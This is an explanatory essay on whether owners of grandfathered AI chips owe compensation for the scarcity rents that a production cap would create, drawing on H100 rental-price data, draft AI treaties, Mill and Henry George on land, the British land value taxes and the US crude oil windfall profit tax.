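# Whether holders of grandfathered AI compute owe compensation for windfall gains

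## How a cap on chip production would enrich those who already own chips

Grandfathered AI compute is artificial intelligence (AI) hardware that its owners acquired before a government restricted supply and may keep on the old terms. One such restriction is a production cap, a binding limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a given period. Researchers who fear that AI will outgrow human control have proposed such caps since 2025. If demand for computing kept growing under a cap, owners of chips already running in data centers would earn more from them without having done anything to cause the increase. They might then owe part of the gain to the public or to the firms that the cap kept out of the market, and a state might or might not have the legal power to collect it. Governments have faced similar problems over land, oil, fishing rights, carbon allowances and silver.

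An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic of AI models. It is used for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has become a common unit for comparing computing capacity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure capacity in "H100-equivalents" and put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each. They explain that a cap is practicable because the supply chain is very narrow, which leaves a regulator few factories to watch. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips,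 ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a type of lithography machine those chips require, and two or three companies dominate the production of the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

### How fixed supply turns into scarcity rent

The owner of a chip keeps it running as long as the hourly price it fetches covers electricity, cooling, space and staff. The purchase price doesn't affect that decision, because the owner has already paid it. In a competitive market, the margin above running costs roughly repays the purchase price. A much higher margin does not last, because it leads people to order new chips, and the added supply brings the hourly price back down.

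The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip market, fits that pattern for the H100's first years. A one-year rental contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 per chip per hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025, after two and a half years of deliveries.

A production cap breaks this chain at the point where high prices call forth new supply. Suppose that ten million identical chips are in service at $2.00 an hour, and that demand grows until users would hire twelve million at that price. With free production, manufacturers sell two million more, and the price settles back near $2.00 if that is enough to repay the cost of a new chip. If a cap holds the total at ten million, the price has to climb until users give up the two million chips they cannot have. How far it climbs depends on how readily they cut back.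 In symbols,

p = p₀ × (D/S)^(1/ε)

where p₀ is the old price, D the number of chips that users would hire at the old price, S the fixed stock, and ε the percentage by which use falls when the price rises 1 percent. With ε at 1, the new price is $2.40. With ε at one half, it is $2.88. The lower value of ε may be nearer the truth for AI computing. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described demand as relatively inelastic for the time being, on the ground that AI tools returned several times what they cost.

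Each of the ten million chips earns the extra 40 or 88 cents, including those bought years earlier at the old price. This is scarcity rent, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep an asset in use, which the owner receives because supply is limited. The cap also extends the time a chip can earn money, because owners retire a chip when its rental income no longer covers its running costs, and a higher rental price delays that point. A buyer would pay up front for all of this expected income, so an owner could realize the gain at once by selling the chip.

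The windfall stays with the holder, meaning the firm, state or person that owned the chip when the cap took effect. Someone who buys an H100 after the cap pays the scarcity price and so makes only an ordinary return.

The gain has limits. Chip makers would also profit from the scarcity, because they could charge more for each chip the cap still allowed, and holders would eventually have to pay those prices to replace worn-out chips. Scher and colleagues describe the life cycle of an AI chip as typically only a few years, so a windfall on a particular chip, unlike one on land, expires unless the law also reserves the replacements for existing holders. If the cap counts chips rather than computing capacity, manufacturers can also loosen it by making each chip faster.

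### What the drafts would leave with existing owners

These gains depend on owners keeping their existing chips, which the proposals generally allow. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Article V would require every cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. According to its notes, governments need not take ownership. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

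Under Article VI, paragraph 7, the coalition's Executive Council, at first just the two leading powers, may limit total annual production of AI chips so that no country can stockpile enough of them to quit the treaty and race ahead. These limits are optional and are meant to leave room for replacing aging chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". They would create little scarcity rent if the council let supply keep pace with demand for approved uses, but a lot if it allowed only replacement. The paragraph doesn't specify a unit for the limit or who may buy the replacements.

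*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also includes production limits. It aims to make training runs above a set size impossible by controlling the hardware. Production quotas, along with export controls and licenses, would be part of the law that fixes how much computing power is on the market and who may have it. Regulators would confiscate illicit chips, while lawful owners would keep theirs under new conditions.

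In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on a list of subjects, from safety review of AI products to electricity bills. It would not close working data centers or take their chips. Its effects would differ from those of a cap on chip production. Factories could go on making chips, but American buyers would have few new places to put them, and the bill would also ban exports for AI use to countries without comparable laws. Uninstalled chips might well get cheaper while computing from existing sites became more expensive. The scarce resource would be powered and permitted space in data centers, so some of the gain could go to the owners of the buildings. One condition for lifting the moratorium bears directly on windfalls. Legislation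 would first have to ensure that AI companies share the wealth they generate with the American people, but the bill would collect nothing from holders while the moratorium lasted.

The same drafts would also restrict what owners may do with their chips, which would tend to lower the chips' value. Article IV of the MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure a run's size. Some models from 2025 exceeded that limit; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations. Under Article VII, inspectors could slow the connections between chips or limit the chips' speed, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss "offline licensing", in which each chip stops or slows down after a fixed number of calculations until a regulator renews its license.

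Restrictions of this kind can erase the scarcity. If a ban on large training runs removed a quarter of the demand in the example above, users would want nine million chips at $2.00 an hour when ten million are in service. With ε at 1, the price would drop to $1.80 and the cap would no longer bind. A training ban would also hurt owners of older chips most, although grandfathering is supposed to favor them. SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that training often gave the best value on H100s, which kept demand for older chips high, while much inference ran best on the newest systems. An owner whose chips were shut down under Article VII would lose nearly everything, and other owners would profit from the reduced supply. Whether holders gained as a group would depend on which of these rules applied and how strictly, and a tax on their gains would have to allow for the possibility that some had none.

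### Chip prices in 2025 and 2026

Owners of H100s made large gains from scarcity in 2025 and 2026, without any cap on chip production. According to SemiAnalysis, the average price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The rise surprised most market observers, who had expected prices to fall because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did the same work at much lower cost. Demand grew more than they had forecast as AI coding agents, image and video generators and freely downloadable models spread. Supply also tightened, because memory prices multiplied, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped planned data centers. By March, H100s were almost impossible to rent on any terms.

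An owner of 10,000 chips in constant use supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year (10,000 chips times 8,760 hours). An extra 65 cents per chip-hour comes to about $57 million a year, close to a fifth of what the chips would have cost at the 2025 price.

Not every owner collected the windfall. AI companies often lease large clusters for four or five years at a fixed price, so if rental prices rise, the tenant benefits until the lease ends. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants who divided up their clusters and sublet them. The quickest gains went to owners with many H100s on short contracts. Any compulsory charge on owners alone could therefore miss some of those who gained and bill others who did not.

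Later figures come from different measures and are not fully comparable with the one-year series. SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. In mid-October, an index of actual deals at neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The clearest year-end figures are for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, gives two indexes of B200 hourly prices for early December. The data firm Ornn's index had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months, and SemiAnalysis's had risen from $5.52 to $6.62.

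Other reports suggested that prices were falling. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX, which rents out part of its own large stock, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. These reports do not necessarily contradict the indexes, which pool many sellers and compare prices three months apart. SpaceX is one seller whose original price was unusually high, and its new price was still above both B200 figures. Ornn recorded a small drop in on-demand prices when new US rules barred Chinese users from renting advanced chips remotely, but treated it as a one-off event. The pooled indexes deserve more weight. They show that chips were still expensive in early December 2026,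 but not that prices would stay high.

### Why a baseline must separate demand from the cap

The shortage of 2026 shows how easily a government could blame a cap for something that demand had done. To measure a windfall it needs a baseline, the value or income that the chips would have had without the cap. The windfall is then the part of the holder's gain that the cap caused and the holder's own work or spending did not. For a fleet of N chips that each run h hours a year,

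annual windfall = N × h × (price under the cap − price without it)

A chip's price under the cap appears on an invoice, but nobody observes what the price would have been without the cap. The obvious substitute is the price on the day before the cap, which may be too high or too low.

The one-year rental price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March, with no cap on production. If a cap had taken effect in October and the price had reached $2.75 instead, the owner of 10,000 chips would be earning about $92 million a year more than at October's price. Only about $35 million of that, from the additional 40 cents an hour, would be due to the cap. A levy on the whole increase would therefore mostly tax gains from a boom in demand.

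A cap can also enrich owners by preventing a fall in price. At the start of 2023 the middle of the price range was $3.05, and new chips helped bring the price down to $1.70 by October 2025. If a cap had taken effect at the start of 2023 and held the price at $3.05, the owner would have been better off by $1.35 an hour, or $118 million a year on the same fleet, even though the price never rose. This may be the more important case for chips, since AI chips ordinarily lose value as better ones arrive.

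The choice of price matters almost as much as the choice of date. In October 2026, the gap between advertised and actual H100 prices was 79 cents, more than the entire rise that had made news in the spring. Other policies also affect prices. The rules on Chinese users probably returned some chips to the market in the same weeks that a government might have been trying to measure the effect of a cap. Chip prices are also a poor guide to the profits of a company that uses its own chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that over 2026 rental prices for chips rose while the price of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies bill their customers, plunged. A firm that sold tokens from its own H100s could have owned a more valuable asset and earned less from it. Taxing that firm on the rental value of its chips would be defensible, since it could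 have rented them out, but it might not have the cash to pay the tax.

### What holders might owe, and what a state might take

Even if everyone agreed on the size of the windfall, three questions would remain, and people often confuse them. The first is the moral question of whether holders owe anyone compensation, and if so, whom. They might owe the public, because its government created the scarcity. They might also owe the firms that the cap shut out, because those firms lost the chance to buy chips like the ones the holders already had. A payment to the treasury would not compensate those firms.

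Whether a state may tax the gain is a separate question from whether the holders owe compensation. A state may have good grounds to tax people who have done nothing wrong, as it does with most taxes. It may also lack the legal power to collect compensation that holders clearly owe morally, for instance because the gain arose before the law that taxes it.

The state might instead owe compensation to the holders. Scher and colleagues note that bringing chips together in monitored sites might, in the United States, involve the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Holders ordered to switch off their chips could make the same claim. If the state had to pay, it would also have to decide whether the price should include the value added by the scarcity its own cap had created.

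Disputes of this kind involve four main arguments. The argument from desert is that benefits should depend on what people did or are, and chip owners did nothing to produce the cap. The argument from investment risk is that owners who would have borne the loss if chip prices had collapsed are entitled to the gain when prices rise. The argument from reliance is that people who invested money relying on existing rules have a claim to protection when the state changes those rules. The argument from unearned increment is that the public has a claim to any increase in an asset's value that society or the law, rather than the owner, created.

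## Land values: Mill, Henry George and the British land taxes

The idea of an unearned increment comes from nineteenth-century arguments about land. As Britain's towns and population grew, the fixed supply of land let landlords collect higher rents whether or not they had improved their estates. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, proposed that the state tax future increases in land value and leave owners the existing value. The American economist Henry George wanted the state to take the whole rent of land without compensating owners. Britain introduced taxes similar to Mill's proposal in 1910 and 1947, but Parliament abolished each within about a decade.

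### Mill's rule: leave today's value, tax the increase

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, Mill argued that when an income keeps growing without any effort by its owners, the state could take the growth as it arose without taking anything from anybody, because general circumstances had created the new wealth. He gave the example of rent, writing that landlords "grow richer, as it were in their sleep, without working, risking, or economizing". Earlier in the book, he had described landlords as the only large class whose income came from owning something that no one had produced.

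Mill proposed first valuing all the land in the country and exempting its value on that date from tax. Some years later, officials would roughly estimate how much land had gained from the growth of population and capital. They could base this on the price of farm produce or, more safely, on the general rise in land prices. Parliament would then impose a general land tax set well below the estimate. Mill thought it unjust to assess each estate separately, because nobody could tell in a single case whether a higher rent came from the growth of society or from the landlord's skill and spending.

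Mill took seriously the objection that society had given up its right to tax rising land values by not using it. For over a century, people in England had bought land at prices that included the prospect of growth, on the implied assurance that the state would tax them like everyone else. Mill answered that owners could keep all of the past increase, and that the state could guarantee them the present market price of their land. Since that price already included the present value of the growth buyers expected, owners would lose nothing they had paid for.

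Mill's guarantee covers the rent growth that buyers already expect. Suppose a field brings in £40 a year, buyers expect the rent to grow by 1 percent a year, and they want a return of 5 percent. They will pay £40 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01), or £1,000. If they expected no growth, they would pay £40 ÷ 0.05, or £800. The guarantee protects the other £200 too, so Mill's rule, read strictly, lets the state tax only the growth that buyers had not foreseen.

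Mill was so careful because, as he pointed out, a special tax on one kind of property falls entirely on the people who own it when the tax begins. Later buyers offer less for the property to make up for the tax, so the original owners bear it even if they sell. Likewise, if a government announced a permanent levy on income from existing AI chips, their resale price would drop at once, and whoever held them that day would bear the whole cost.

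### George: take the rent and pay nothing

George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879) sold several million copies and made land taxation a popular cause in Britain. Its chapter on compensation, *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*, is largely an attack on Mill. George objected that Mill's plan would let landlords keep forever the whole advantage they had on the day their land was valued. He conceded only that the plan might be better than nothing.

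George thought even less of buying the landlords out. He saw that market prices include expected growth in rents, so taxpayers would be paying landlords for rents that did not yet exist. In the example above, a government that borrowed £1,000 at 5 percent to buy the field would pay £50 a year in interest to collect £40 in rent.

George argued that rent belongs to the community because the whole community creates its value. Landlords take it from current production every year, so ending the practice would stop a present wrong rather than reopen an old one. He did not think that buying land honestly gave landlords a right to the rent. Under the common law, someone who buys land in good faith from a seller without good title loses it to the true owner, along with any house he has built on it, and may have to hand over past profits as well. Under George's gentler proposal, owners would keep their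 titles, buildings and other improvements. The state would collect the annual value of the bare land as a tax and abolish its other taxes, a scheme that became known as the single tax.

Compensation also caused George's quarrel with the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. In *Social Statics* (1851), Spencer called private ownership of land unjust and wanted the community to compensate the owners and take it back. He later gave up the idea, explaining in a passage of his autobiography reproduced in *Herbert Spencer, Henry George, and the Land Question, Part 1* that he had come to see taking back land on those terms as "a losing transaction". In *A Perplexed Philosopher* (1892), George accused him of selling out to the landed classes and called the passage on compensation the one weak spot in Spencer's original chapter. A reviewer for The Spectator replied in 1893 that Spencer had believed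 in compensation from the first. The reviewer was right, and George must have known it, since he had quoted Spencer on compensation in 1879. Both men thought the public would gain little or nothing by paying landlords the full market price, but Spencer concluded that landlords should keep the land, while George opposed paying them.

George's fullest argument is in the book's third part, *Recantation* (George 1892), and it extends well beyond land. He separated true property, which people make by their labor, from "spurious property", which has value only as long as the state enforces a privilege. Along with land and slaves, he counted trade monopolies, protective tariffs and hereditary pensions as spurious. He argued that the price of a privilege reflects an expectation that the state will maintain it, whereas the price of a house reflects work already done. He saw no duty to compensate people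 for disappointed expectations, just as a government that makes peace doesn't compensate those who invested in the hope of war. Buyers had no better claim than the original holders, because a seller cannot pass on a moral right he never had.

He set two limits on this. The state should pay when it destroys a building to make way for a public work, or when it requisitions goods, horses or ships. He also conceded that the objection to retroactivity might have weight if a government tried to take profits already made from a tariff. Both limits would help chip owners, because the state would have to pay for any chips it seized, and a levy would be easier to justify if it applied only to future income.

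### The increment value duty of 1910

In the 1906 general election, 52 percent of Liberal candidates endorsed land taxation, according to *The Lloyd George Land Taxes* (Douglas, 2011). In 1907 and 1908 the House of Lords, where landowners dominated, blocked bills to value Scottish land. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, then put a national land valuation into his 1909 budget, because by custom the Lords let budgets through. The Speaker of the Commons would allow the valuation there only if it served a current tax, so Lloyd George added several small land taxes. He expected them to raise £0.5 million of the £14.2 million in new taxation. The Lords rejected the budget anyway, and it became law only after a general election.

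The main tax in the UK Parliament's *Finance (1909-10) Act, 1910* was the increment value duty, which charged owners £1 for every full £5 by which the value of a site, without its buildings, had risen since 30 April 1909. The duty was due when an owner sold the land, let it for more than fourteen years or died. Companies paid at set intervals. The Act included exemptions for agricultural land, small houses and owner-occupied property.

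Two provisions of the Act could reduce the duty below 20 percent of the full rise in a site's value. Officials first deducted an allowance of 10 percent of the site's earlier value from the rise. An owner could also replace the 1909 valuation with a higher price from any sale in the previous twenty years. If a site worth £1,000 in 1909 later sold for £1,500, the rise was £500, the allowance was £100, and the duty on the remaining £400 was £80. If the owner had paid £1,300 for the same site in 1895, the rise was only £200 and the allowance was £130, so he owed £14. Owners who had bought at a high price could therefore recover their loss before they owed any duty.

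The Spectator (1909), which had little sympathy for the tax, called Mill's proposal almost identical to it. The baselines were indeed similar, but the Act used a method Mill had rejected. It required the state to work out a separate land value for every site, whereas Mill wanted a rough estimate for the whole country and a tax kept well within that estimate.

To value the land, the government sent out 10.5 million copies of a form that asked owners to describe their property and estimate its site value, with a £50 fine for not returning it, according to Works in Progress' *The failure of the land value tax* (2025). Most buyers had paid a single price for land and building together, so the bare land had no market price of its own. Douglas reports that Edgar Harper, the chief valuer, later thought the form had asked far too many unnecessary questions. By 1920 officials had made about 7,750,000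 original valuations, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1920), the record of parliamentary debates.

Landowners challenged the Act in court, and a judgment in February 1914 invalidated all valuations of agricultural land. Other rulings widened the tax's reach. Austen Chamberlain, chancellor after the First World War and a longtime opponent of the duties, told the Commons in 1919 that some owners had become liable in circumstances Parliament never intended, while other sites could no longer be valued at all (Hansard 1919). Builders suffered most, because the Act calculated the site value on a sale by subtracting set deductions from the whole price. If a builder got a good price for a house, part of his profit could be counted as a rise in the value of the land.

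Works in Progress blames the duties for a fall in house building from 100,000 houses in 1909 to 61,000 in 1912. The duties could plausibly have contributed, since cheaper building land was poorer collateral for builders' loans, but the timing alone can't show how much of the fall they caused.

In an answer printed in Hansard (1920), Chamberlain said the land values duties had raised £1,329,000 up to March 1920, while collecting them and running the Valuation Department had cost about £5 million. This comparison slightly overstates the cost of the duties, because the department also valued property for death duties and other purposes. The increment value duty had raised only £648,000, according to a later answer in Hansard's *Land Duties* (1931).

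Chamberlain announced the repeal in April 1920, when Lloyd George was prime minister. He told the Commons that the duties were unworkable and had produced hardly any revenue (Hansard 1920). That year's Finance Act ended the duties, dropped the arrears and let anyone who had paid reclaim the money within six months, and most of it was returned. Parliament allowed refunds partly because an earlier chancellor had promised that people who paid the duty on undeveloped land during the war would not end up worse off than those who had not.

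Only one of the four taxes survived, the mineral rights duty, which was charged on what landowners received from mining companies. Chamberlain kept it because it was simple to run, and it had raised £5,816,000 by March 1931. Officials could read a mining royalty off an account, but they had to estimate the 1909 value of a bare site. Chips are an intermediate case, because their rents are on record but officials would have to estimate the baseline.

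### The development charge of 1947

The second British attempt resembles a chip cap more closely because it dealt with a scarcity that the law created. *An assessment of historic attempts to capture land value uplift* (Jones, Morgan and Stephens, 2018) describes how the state nationalized the right to develop land in 1947. Owners now needed permission to build, and the state no longer owed them anything for refusing it. Fields with permission became more valuable because most fields had none.

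The Town and Country Planning Act took all of that gain. Officials subtracted the land's value in its existing use from its value with permission and charged 100 percent of the difference, according to *Labour flawed land acts*, a page on a site that campaigns for land value taxation. A farm field worth £100 for grazing and £1,000 for housing would carry a charge of £900. In return, the government set up a £300 million fund for people who owned land when the Act came into force. A speech in Hansard's *Town and Country Planning Bill* describes the fund as a single payment for the loss of development rights, which owners would share according to their claims. The Act was thus a version of Mill's bargain, in which the state paid owners something for the development value they already had and took all development value from then on.

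Under the 100 percent charge, an owner who sold a field for housing could expect no more than a farmer would have paid, and so had little reason to sell. *Town and Country Planning Act 1947*, an entry in a wiki on George's ideas, holds that the charge removed the incentive to bring land forward and helped to freeze the market. Supporters of land taxes have a motive to blame the rate rather than the principle of the tax, but their explanation follows directly from the arithmetic.

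The Conservatives won power in 1951, before the government had paid out the fund. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, complained that he had inherited a commitment to pay £300 million in the middle of 1953 and a charge on almost every developer (Hansard, *Town and Country Planning Bill*). His bill both abolished the charge and cancelled the payments (Hansard (1952)). The following February, the minister told the Commons that taxpayers would be glad not to pay £300 million at that time, and might in the end pay only a small part of it. He added that nobody had sent a deputation to defend the charge (Hansard (1953)). The *Town and Country Planning Act 1954* based the remaining compensation on the 1947 claims and wound up the board that had run the scheme (UK Parliament (1954)).

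For chips, the timing of the charge may matter as much as the rate. A British developer owed the charge on starting to build, even though the country needed developers to build. A landowner who expected a change of government could wait, because land does not wear out. Waiting would be expensive for chip owners, because a chip loses most of its useful life in a few years. If a levy fell due each year on every chip, whether or not it was sold or rented out, owners could not avoid it by holding chips back.

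### Which part of a chip's price each view reaches

George's views would not easily support a tax on chips. He regarded the right to a produced thing as absolute, and considered income tax no better than highway robbery. He answered the argument that society helps make every product valuable by saying that society's contribution raises the value of land, and that the state can collect it there. By that reasoning, the state could take the ground rent of a data center but would have to leave the machines untaxed. Chips also wear out, so the owner of an H100 can't collect rent on it forever, as a landlord can on land.

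A production cap changes the case because it gives owners a legal privilege on top of the product itself. The nearest example on George's list is the protective tariff. A factory behind a tariff is still the product of labor, and its owner has every right to it. But the tariff also lets the owner charge a higher price by keeping competitors out, and George classed that extra amount as the spurious kind of property. Owners of grandfathered chips would be in the same position, since part of their income would come from a law that stopped others from making more chips.

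George's remedy for a tariff, however, was to abolish it. He never proposed keeping a monopoly and taxing its profits. Abolishing a cap on chips would defeat its purpose if the cap existed for safety. His treatment of land suggests an alternative. Somebody has to have exclusive use of each plot, so George proposed leaving owners in possession and taking only the rent. If a government has good reason to cap the number of chips, it could likewise let holders keep theirs and take what the cap adds to the price. This goes beyond anything George wrote, but it is a fair use of his argument.

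In the earlier example, an H100 rents for $1.70 an hour in October, demand alone would raise the rent to $2.35 by March, and a cap raises it to $2.75. George's argument applies only to the 40 cents added by the cap. He would have let the owner keep the 65 cents from demand, because it is a gain on a product that anyone was free to make. Read literally, Mill's rule applies to the whole $1.05, because he asked only whether owners had caused the increase.

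Mill's reasons support a narrower claim than his rule. In his theory of value, Mill distinguished goods that exist in a fixed quantity from goods that labor and capital can multiply. The price of the first type depends on demand, with cost as a floor, while the price of the second returns in the long run to the cost of production. Uncapped chips are of the second type. The fall in H100 prices between 2023 and 2025 shows that they don't provide an income that constantly tends to rise. Chips resemble Mill's land only once a cap binds.

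The gap between the two views should also narrow with time. Suppose that after two years the hourly price is still $2.75 under the cap, but new chips would have brought it back to $1.80 if production had been unrestricted. The cap then accounts for 95 cents of the price, and demand for only 10 cents of the rise since October. Most of the gain that at first seemed to come from demand now comes from the cap, which has kept out the chips that would have lowered the price.

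Mill's baseline needs adjusting for an asset that wears out. Suppose a chip is worth $25,000 on valuation day and buyers expect it to be worth $15,000 a year later, but the cap keeps its price at $22,000. Under the method Britain used for land in 1910, the owner has lost $3,000 and owes nothing, although the chip is worth $7,000 more than buyers expected. A suitable baseline would follow the decline buyers expected on valuation day. This fits Mill's reasoning, because those who paid $25,000 had already allowed for the fall.

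The valuation date would be just as important. If officials valued chips after the market had begun to expect a cap, the exempt price would already include part of the windfall. Proposals for caps have been public since 2025, so even a date before the law passed might be too late. But with an early date, people who bought later at the scarcity price would appear to have made a gain they never had. One remedy, suggested by the 1910 Act, would be to let owners use the price they paid as the baseline whenever it was higher than the official valuation.

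Chips are much easier to value than land in one respect. Every building plot is different, and Britain's valuers struggled to separate the value of the land from the value of what people had built on it. H100s are much alike, and published indexes track their rental price. A government could therefore follow Mill's recommendation and estimate the increase in value for each model of chip, without examining each owner's books. A firm that earned more than its rivals through better cooling or software would keep the difference. The government would still have to estimate what prices would have been without the cap, a problem the 1910 duty avoided by taxing any rise, whatever its cause.

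### If the state takes unearned gains, must it make good unearned losses?

According to Works in Progress, Edwardian landowners replied that rent was a reward for risking savings in an uncertain market, and that taxing the excess on investments that did well made as little sense as compensating people for those that did badly. Chip owners could make the same argument with more justification, since H100 rental prices fell for two and a half years and no government offered to share the owners' losses.

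A one-sided tax seems unfair because the state shares in investors' gains but not their losses. Suppose an investor buys $10 million of chips that are equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of $4 million. On average the investor breaks even. A 50 percent tax on gains, with nothing back for losses, would leave the investor with either a $2 million gain or a $4 million loss. That is an average loss of $1 million, so careful investors would stop buying chips.

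George answered that the state has no business protecting investors from loss, because prudent people would end up paying for reckless ones. This is a good reason not to compensate losses, but not a reason to tax ordinary gains, which George didn't want to do. He objected to landlords' rent on the grounds that it had never been a return on investment. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an answer closer to Mill's. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, a later book with the same title as Mill's, he thought a remedy for unearned gains more plausible where prices move mainly in one direction, as when growing scarcity makes one kind of property steadily more expensive. His chief example was land in a country with a growing population, though he noted that even there cheaper transport could bring farm rents down. Chip prices have risen and fallen sharply, so Sidgwick's argument can't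 justify taxing their ordinary rises.

The objection is much weaker against a levy on the cap's effect alone. Suppose the cap adds $3 million to the value of the investor's chips however the market turns out. The investor now either gains $7 million or loses $1 million. A levy of exactly $3 million restores the original bet, a gain or loss of $4 million. The levy takes none of the winnings from that bet, so the investor has no losses to set against it. A government would not know the exact figure, which is a good reason to follow Mill's advice and set the tax well below the estimate.

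Symmetry still applies to losses that the state causes. If a government claims the holders' gains because its own rule produced them, it should also count the losses that the same set of rules imposes. If a ban on large training runs made older chips less valuable, officials should subtract that loss from the windfall. George's principles would go further for owners who had to switch off their machines permanently, and would require compensation, since he accepted it when the state took or destroyed produced goods. He would regard a fall in price after a training ban as only a disappointed expectation.

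Britain twice tried to offset landowners' gains and losses with cash payments. Under a planning act of 1932, local councils could in theory charge owners who gained from a town plan, and had to pay owners who lost by it. The Spectator (1960) called the act a complete failure. The second attempt was the 1947 fund, which the government cancelled before paying. Setting losses against gains within a single tax bill is less ambitious, and the 1910 Act did a version of this for owners who had bought at a high price.

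A relief like that has its own drawback. In the unlucky case above, the investor has lost $1 million even with the help of the cap, and a levy would raise the loss to $4 million. Under the 1910 rule the investor would owe nothing, because the chips are still worth less than they cost. But the cap would then have covered three quarters of the investor's market loss, and the investor would have paid nothing for that protection.

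## Earlier investments: US crude oil in 1980 and British utilities in 1997

Mill and George could support a tax on land rent without worrying that it would reduce the supply of land, but oil wells, power stations and AI chips exist only because someone paid for them without knowing what they would earn. Their owners can argue that whoever would have borne the loss should keep the gain. Despite this argument, the United States taxed oil from existing wells in 1980 as it lifted price controls, and in 1997 Britain taxed utilities that it had privatised years earlier.

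### Old oil and new oil

In August 1971, the federal government froze most prices, including that of American crude oil, which then cost just over $3 a barrel. It kept the controls on oil after lifting the others, and from 1973 it held oil from existing wells to a lower price than new oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, oil from properties that began producing before 1973 sold for $5.86 a barrel in 1979. Newer oil sold for $13.06, and the few types exempt from controls sold for about $18.50.

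In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would phase out the controls by the end of September 1981. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected this to add more than $400 billion to the industry's profits by 1990, and many people doubted that Congress would accept decontrol without a tax on the gain. Carter signed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act a year later. Despite its name, it was an excise on barrels of oil, a form that Congress evidently chose to simplify enforcement, according to the US Department of Justice. For each barrel, the producer owed

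tax = rate × (selling price − base price)

The base price was roughly what that type of oil had sold for in 1979, and it rose with inflation. The rate depended on which of three tiers the oil was in. The last two columns below apply the rates for large oil companies to the average world price in 1980, $32.37, leaving out state taxes.

| Tier | Type of oil | Rate | Base price in 1980 | Tax per barrel | Left to the producer |
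|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most oil from reservoirs in production before 1979 | 70% | $12.81 | $13.69 | $18.68 |
| 2 | Oil from very small wells and a naval reserve | 60% | $15.20 | $10.30 | $22.07 |
| 3 | Newly discovered oil, heavy oil and oil that needed costly recovery methods | 30% | $16.55 | $4.75 | $27.62 |

Smaller independent producers paid lower rates in the first two tiers, and Congress later cut the rate on newly discovered oil to 22.5 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983) quotes the House of Representatives' explanation that rates were high on oil whose production would barely respond to a higher price and low on oil whose production would respond. The owner of a flowing well would keep pumping whether oil sold for $13 or $32, but a company deciding whether to explore might need the prospect of $32.

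The tax raised far less than Congress had planned. Officials had projected $393 billion for 1980 to 1990, but the government collected $80 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which reduced income tax receipts by some $37 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the net gain at about $38 billion, or 17 percent of the $223 billion in the original forecast. The forecasters had assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but prices fell, while inflation pushed the base price for the first tier up to $19.54 by the spring of 1988. The average world price that year was $13.25, so there was no windfall left to tax. In fiscal 1987 the tax brought in $15 million, against a forecast of $52.5 billion.

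The Congressional Research Service estimated how much oil the tax kept in the ground by assuming how strongly output responds to price. If a 10 percent lower price reduces output by 2 percent, the tax reduced production by 320 million barrels between 1980 and 1986, or 1.2 percent of domestic production. If it reduces output by 8 percent, the loss was 1,269 million barrels, or 4.8 percent. Later research has tended to find weak responses, which favors the lower half of that range. The calculation uses a single response for all oil, so it can't show whether the low rate on new oil protected exploration as Congress intended. It also measures the loss relative to decontrol without the tax. Decontrol and the tax together probably increased production compared with the old price controls.

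Congress repealed the tax in August 1988. By then it raised almost nothing but still required paperwork. About a million people and institutions counted as producers, many of them landowners with a small share in a well, and someone had to assign each property's oil to the right tier. Members of Congress also worried about growing oil imports and an industry that had lost about a third of its jobs since 1982.

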